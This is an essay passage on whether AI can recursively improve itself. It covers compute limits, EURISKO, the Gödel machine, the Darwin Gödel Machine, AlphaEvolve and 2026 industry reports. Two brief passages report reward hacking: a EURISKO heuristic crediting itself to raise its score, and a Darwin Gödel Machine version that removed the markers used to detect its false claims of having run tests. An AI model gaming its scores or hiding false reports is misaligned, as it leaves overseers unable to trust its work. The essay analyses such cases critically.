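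His point about efficiency is the most important, because it could remove the limits in the table. If a software improvement doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments that the same chips can support, research output doubles at any elasticity. But this holds only if a model that needs less compute for the same ability is just as good for testing. If researchers can learn what they need only from runs that use a large fixed amount of compute, they can't run more experiments by making software more efficient.

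### Gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithmic improvements save a similar share of compute at every model size, while others save far more on large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to published results and found that improvements whose savings grew with scale had contributed negligibly. Its overall estimates imply that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

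Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain by removing well-known innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of ten, and others in the literature explained less than another factor of ten. Together these account for less than a factor of 100 of the 22,000-fold gain.

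They then trained models of several sizes using transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design transformers replaced. The advantage of transformers grew with the amount of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the largest models and added other published estimates, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the change to transformers. They also found that Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, helped large models more. Efficiency had thus improved by a factor of tens of thousands for companies training the largest models, but much more slowly for small models.

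This is some of the best evidence for the hardware objection. Suppose a new design cuts the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of 2, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. For a model trained with a million times more compute, the factor would be 128. A researcher with only a small computer would see the factor of 2, might not pursue the idea, and couldn't get the larger saving anyway. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that limits on compute could make such improvements harder to discover and use, and might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

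They are clearly right about using the improvements, but the case is weaker for discovering them. Google's researchers trained the larger of the original transformers in 2017 on eight chips in three and a half days. DeepMind worked out Chinchilla scaling in 2022 by training more than 400 models, most of them far smaller than the largest of the time, and then confirmed it on a big one. Researchers can measure an advantage at several small sizes and see whether it grows, as Gundlach's group did. They can still be wrong about much larger sizes, so an AI on fixed hardware would probably need to run some large tests, but others could be small.

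### Chips, memory and power

A single Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, about ten times Moravec's estimate for a human brain. The largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of chips of that class or better. Linksvayer was right to expect the hardware to arrive on schedule.

Buying more hardware has become harder. At its recent growth rate, the total supply of AI chips doubles roughly every seven months, but each chip also needs fast memory, a building and electricity. In October 2025 the memory maker SK Hynix said that customers had already claimed its entire output for 2026. Its competitor Micron was building a factory in Idaho but did not expect it to produce chips until 2027. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's main problem was a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to it, and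 that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. More money can ease these shortages over several years, but an AI that became able to improve itself could not end them within a week.

In the production function, research output is a fixed multiple of compute if the elasticity is below 1 and AI labour is practically unlimited. The multiple is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 32 at 0.83. Research would first speed up by that multiple, and then its output could grow only as fast as the supply of useful experiments. Hardware would therefore set the pace after the first jump, unless better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. The old objection still holds in this form. It is a serious reason to doubt a takeoff within hours but a much weaker reason to expect one to take decades, because the first jump needs no new chips and nobody has measured how large it would be.

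## The objection that no seed AI existed

Recursive self-improvement could not begin on any hardware until somebody built a self-improving AI, and in 2002 nobody had. In the February thread on milestones, Leitl asked Goertzel whether there was any reason to expect better results than those of "Lenat & Co", whose record he called "not overwhelming". Atkins quoted the question in her reply but cited no successful case.

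Some AI researchers used the term *bootstrap fallacy* for the belief that a machine could learn and improve itself indefinitely. According to Hall, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, had listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. Fifty years of attempts had produced programs that learned from experience but only within an area fixed in advance, and more general programs that "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Chimpanzees also learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Hall accepted that many particular machines had stopped improving, but he concluded that a machine able to improve itself without limit was possible. He thought the case against it mainly generalised from brains and programs that were not yet capable enough.

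### How AM found mathematics

The programs most often cited as failures were Lenat's AM and EURISKO, which Hall thought had come closest to success. Lenat built AM in the mid-1970s to discover mathematical concepts. It started with ideas about finite sets and 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing what to investigate and judging the results.

AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. To invent a concept, it altered one of these programs and looked for things that passed the new test. For example, the test for a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it had a test for lists of lists. It got from sets to arithmetic through many such steps.

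*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains why AM had worked and why it stopped. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. Lenat now thought AM's success looked rather like a fluke. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes seldom gave anything useful. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown) describes a related limit. AM could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so it did number theory with rules of thumb made for sets.

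### How EURISKO changed its own rules

Lenat's remedy was to let a program work on heuristics the way AM had worked on mathematical concepts. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, some more than a page of code, and almost any change made them useless. Over about six years Lenat divided the code among dozens of smaller "slots", each with a narrow purpose, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of changes then began to produce good heuristics.

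EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as everything else, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics. In one case it tried to generalise a successful rule by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when the rule might be relevant. The new version passed the test more often but was not actually relevant any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that replacement. It then tracked how well these rules performed and kept two of them. This was a small example of a program getting better at improving itself.

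EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet under about a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand and gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982 under revised rules.

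Many of the discoveries were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The program also had a lot of help from Lenat. It ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he removed rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%.

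EURISKO's results in other fields were mixed. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts. Of these, 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional chips, where about one plausible candidate in 500 was worth keeping. Lenat concluded that a discovery program should work in fields that people had hardly explored, which fits the objection that easy improvements come first.

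EURISKO's access to its own code also caused trouble. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Since heuristics could alter any safeguard in the code, Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

Lenat was optimistic in 1983, but he soon moved on to Cyc. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM's promise "was not borne out" and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. He credited EURISKO with showing that a discovery program's notation must closely match the meaning of the ideas it expresses. EURISKO could extend its own notation a little, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat created most of the notation and made many of the decisions about which discoveries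 to keep, so the program's record is weak evidence of how far it could have gone alone.

### Webmind, Novamente and the institute's plans

In 2002 the believers had plans for new systems but no results from them. Before Novamente, Goertzel had led research at Webmind Inc., a company in New York and Belo Horizonte. Webmind's 2001 bankruptcy notice described three years of work on an "AI Engine" that was supposed to reach human-level intelligence when complete. The company had planned to finish it by mid-2002 but ran out of money first. A week after Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, Goertzel (2001) wrote about the collapse in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*.

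Several dozen of the company's AI developers kept working for a time without pay. By June, about a dozen former employees were planning a new firm with Goertzel. Its business plan, Cognitive Bioscience (2001), proposed selling software for analysing gene and protein data. The AI Engine was unfinished when the company failed, so the episode is better evidence about the funding of AI companies after the dot-com crash than about self-improvement.

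Goertzel described a plan for Novamente, the successor to Webmind's system, to rewrite its own schemas, but the experiments had not yet begun. Leitl called it "a genuinely interesting experiment" and asked him to tell the list how well self-modification went. In his June 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, Goertzel still wrote about schema learning as something Novamente "would" do, and the system never became a seed AI.

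The Singularity Institute had made even less progress. It planned a new programming language, Flare, which Yudkowsky called necessary but "not the be-all and end-all of AI" in *Milestones for GISAI*. The first milestone for the AI itself was still to get its parts working separately. The institute never built a seed AI and later focused on how to make advanced AI safe.

### What the failures could prove

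Yudkowsky had already given a reply in 1998, when he told Hanson that a mind optimising itself had no precedent in nature. If the process is new, the lack of earlier examples does not show that it is impossible. But EURISKO and the other failed programs were attempts at something close to this process, so their failures are some evidence for the objection.

How much the failed attempts count as evidence depends on how likely each was to succeed. If ten programs each had a one-in-ten chance, all ten would fail about 35% of the time, which would be unsurprising. If each had an even chance, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand times. The record is therefore strong evidence that self-improvement was not easy with the methods and computers of the time, but much weaker evidence about far more capable programs.

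In his September 1998 answer to Hanson, Yudkowsky described AM and EURISKO as examples of a single level of intelligence, which produces a spurt of ideas and then levels off. He thought a program could reach the next level only through changes to its basic architecture. A decade later he added that EURISKO's changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple rules, so it was unsurprising that they did not lead to many further changes.

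This is mostly right, but Lenat did let EURISKO change its architecture. He had stored the program's main control loop as editable concepts so that it could rewrite them, and the attempts "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. EURISKO therefore lacked the competence to rewrite itself successfully. This supports Yudkowsky's idea of a threshold and Leitl's objection equally, because nobody on the lists knew how to build a program that was competent enough.

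Another reason EURISKO's stall can't decide between them is that both views predict it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if you turn a capable process on itself, you should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", as *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the post. "Foom" was his word for a sudden rise to superintelligence. His theory predicts that a program below the threshold will run out of ideas, and the sceptics predicted the same for programs at any level of ability.

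In April 2002 Yudkowsky joked on the Extropians list, "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years. Suuuure." The joke was about a scenario Spike Jones had imagined, in which a superintelligence secretly moved everybody into a simulation at the moment of the Singularity. People inside would wonder why AI had not taken off when everything needed for it seemed to be in place. Yudkowsky was joking that AI's long stagnation looked suspiciously like the cover story for such a simulation. Out of context, the remark looks like a sarcastic reply to the objection, claiming that AI had advanced a great deal even if no program had taken off. But it gives no evidence of progress, and the joke depends on AI seeming to have stagnated.

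The lack of examples was also a problem for the believers. They could reasonably say that EURISKO's failure did not show how a better program would behave, but without a better program they could not observe how fast one would improve itself. Yudkowsky's estimate of one hour to one year could only come from theory.

### Mahoney's request for a model

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted to SL4 in June 2008, Matt Mahoney asked for something less demanding than a seed AI, namely a simulated world in which simple agents made themselves more intelligent. The agents had to work out how to improve by themselves, so he excluded evolution under an externally imposed fitness test and agents that were given instructions on how to improve. He asked why anyone should believe that people were about to produce the real thing if nobody could produce even a toy version.

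His argument in favour was that the human genome holds, by his estimate, only about ten million bits of relevant information, far less than a person learns, so people should be able to understand their own design. On the other side, he suggested that an agent able to recognise a more intelligent agent reliably would already have to be that intelligent, and he claimed that no program can output a program of greater *algorithmic complexity* (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output).

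Peter de Blanc disproved the last claim with a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number each time. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can be as simple as the first, so at some point a machine must produce a more complex one. McCabe, who quoted the proof, accepted it but thought complexity in this sense was beside the point. A billion personal computers are hardly more complex than one, since a short program can describe a billion copies, yet they can do far more work. The growth in de Blanc's example is also tiny, since numbering a million machines takes only about 20 bits.

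Stuart Armstrong offered what he called a "crude simplistic model", in which agents with artificial handicaps improve by removing them. Mahoney objected that such agents could never become more intelligent than they had been without the handicaps, and that they still needed a way to tell whether they had removed a handicap. Armstrong admitted that a "big hole" remained between his simple models and human-level self-improvement.

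Mahoney then tried to build a model himself. An agent could make a randomly altered copy of itself and play chess against it, and the loser would die. He saw that the copy might cheat by killing its opponent after losing its queen, and that progress would end once the agents played chess perfectly. Factoring larger and larger numbers would be an endless test, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

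Mahoney's chess idea worked better than he expected. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played against itself, and overtook one of the best chess programs after four hours on thousands of specialised chips. But its learning method never changed, so it improved itself only weakly in Yudkowsky's sense. Mahoney also suggested letting agents invent problems that are easy to check. The Absolute Zero Reasoner practised programming in a similar way in 2025. He had expected the idea to fail because altered copies would on average be worse than their parents. Training avoids this by calculating which changes are likely to help.

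In September 2008 Mahoney announced his own "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper defining self-improvement. A member called Denis replied that self-rewriting was "only an illusion", since a program that changes its code is equivalent to a fixed program that changes its data. Mahoney largely agreed, and admitted that under his definitions a program that rewrote itself was no different from a simple program with a goal.

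His next attempt was a list of examples. Books about how to write books might count as self-improvement, and so might using computers to design faster computers. Machine learning, education, evolution and economic growth did not, because they brought in outside information or because the system's goals differed from those of the agents inside it. This would exclude most of Hanson's historical comparisons and any AI that improves by learning from new data about the world. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, an undated message to another list, Mahoney guessed that even the simplest such system might have to contain a description of its own hardware or programming language and a model of its environment, whose size nobody knew.

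### From proofs to tests

The kind of mathematical model Mahoney wanted arguably already existed. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that contains a description of its own code and hardware, a measure of success, and a procedure that searches for proofs. When the program proves that a rewrite will bring more success than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite. It can rewrite any of its software, including the proof search.

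The Gödel machine's hardware stays the same, and so do its rules of proof until it can prove that changing them would help. The proof requirement deals with Mahoney's worry about testing, because the machine never has to judge a more intelligent successor by trial. It also makes the design almost unusable. A program can sometimes prove that a new sorting routine gives the same answers in fewer steps, but it can't prove that a new kind of neural network will do better on data nobody has collected. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that such proofs are extremely hard to construct. The Gödel machine remained a theory with no measured gains.

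In May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaced the proofs with tests. It began as a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program that let the model read and edit files. The agent examined its own failures on programming problems, then proposed and made a change to its Python program. The system tested the new version and archived it if it still worked. Later rounds could start from any archived version, even a mediocre one, which helped the search get past dead ends.

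After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%, and its score on a second test had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself better tools for editing files and had started making several attempts at a problem and choosing among them. When the researchers stopped it from changing the part that proposed changes, it improved less. This is some of the first good evidence that a program can benefit from getting better at improving itself, which EURISKO had managed only in small ways and with Lenat's help.

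The language model that supplied nearly all of the agent's intelligence never changed. The researchers also held constant the tests and the method for choosing which version to develop next. One version repeated EURISKO's old trick. When the researchers asked it to stop falsely reporting that it had run tests, it got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same month, affected the training of the models themselves. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes it as an agent for improving algorithms, including those that train the models it runs on. People give it a program and an automatic way of scoring the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the best-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes.

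AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These are useful savings for a company of that size, but the self-improvement loop was weak and slow. If each round cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve it, and Google DeepMind said each round took months. People still chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and trained the next Gemini.

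### Reports from AI companies

Later in 2025 some experts still thought AI was a long way from doing AI research. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that makes training data for AI programmers, told Transformer that models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. In METR's tests, models beat human experts at research tasks for the first two hours and then fell behind. Erdil's judgement was outdated by the following May, when an AI was translating Bun, though with an engineer directing the work.

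Most of the evidence on AI research since then comes from AI companies, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic asks its new models to speed up code that trains a small AI. In June 2026 it reported that the average speed-up had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times in roughly a year. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

This large gain does not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times faster, because its engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code they use every day. AlphaEvolve's 1% is probably a better guide to how much a single improvement to such code can save, although it came from an older and weaker model. The test also has a clear goal, and success can be measured simply by timing the code, so it is closer to what Yudkowsky called optimization than to a change of architecture.

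Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. According to Schlak, Anthropic's developers still have to check that code line by line because too much of it does not work. AI can therefore write most of the code while speeding up the work much less. If writing code took 30% of a researcher's time and AI cut that time by 80%, the researcher would work about 1.3 times as fast, before counting time spent checking the code.

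A third figure covers more than code. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. If the ratings are even roughly right, AI went in six months from assisting with nearly all of the work to directing a substantial part of it. The ratings do not show whether Claude led the parts that matter most for progress.

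OpenAI has published a different kind of measure, the median researcher's daily spending on AI. According to Willison, the company's chart shows this rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending over 250 working days would come to $150,000, as much as many engineers earn in a year. Willison guessed that a steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is evidence that researchers find the models useful, but it doesn't measure what they discover.

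Other findings give less support to a runaway. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This finding also comes from Anthropic, but the company had just reported a large increase in Claude's share of the research, so it had no obvious reason to understate the effect. AI can take over a quarter of the work without doubling the pace if the rest still takes as long as before.

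In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do the research itself. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge work on their own subject harshly. The results still fit the other evidence, because the agents succeeded at the part of research that a computer can check and failed at the part that needs judgement.

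### What would count as a seed AI

People now disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has already begun, partly because they define it differently. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from an AI's abilities to its improvement, while others require the feedback to be strong. By the looser definition, EURISKO qualified in 1983 and every leading AI company qualifies now. Cunningham's group estimated that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

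To be a *seed AI* in Yudkowsky's sense, an AI needs not only feedback but also the ability to understand its own design, change it and tell whether the change was an improvement. The April 2002 SL4 message *definitions of pattern* also distinguished optimisations that make an AI reach the same results faster from "true systemic changes" that alter which problems it explores. The training-code test measures such speedups. A new network design that let an AI learn things its predecessor could not would be a systemic change.

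Today's models contain a great deal of information about how people build systems like them. They can rewrite the programs around them within minutes and write large parts of the code that trains their successors. But Schlak reported in July 2026 that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI and who was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that people still chose which part of the code an AI should improve. Yang considered checking the results the larger gap, since an AI that can't tell good work from bad may stop improving after one round. Mahoney had raised the same problem in 2008.

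At present, the self-improving system is a company that includes an AI, much like the computer makers Clemmensen described in 1996. A clear demonstration of a seed AI would have to work without most of the company. Researchers could give an AI a fixed stock of chips and one instruction, to produce a more capable successor, and then give the successor the same chips and instruction. At least two rounds are necessary, the first to show that the AI can build something better and the second to test whether the successor is also better at building AIs. Independent testers would have to measure the results, because EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine both inflated their own scores.

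Nobody has published such a demonstration. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Schlak he saw about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune knows the technical obstacles well, but he also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build a self-improving AI. Yang was unsure whether AI models could ever improve themselves without people.
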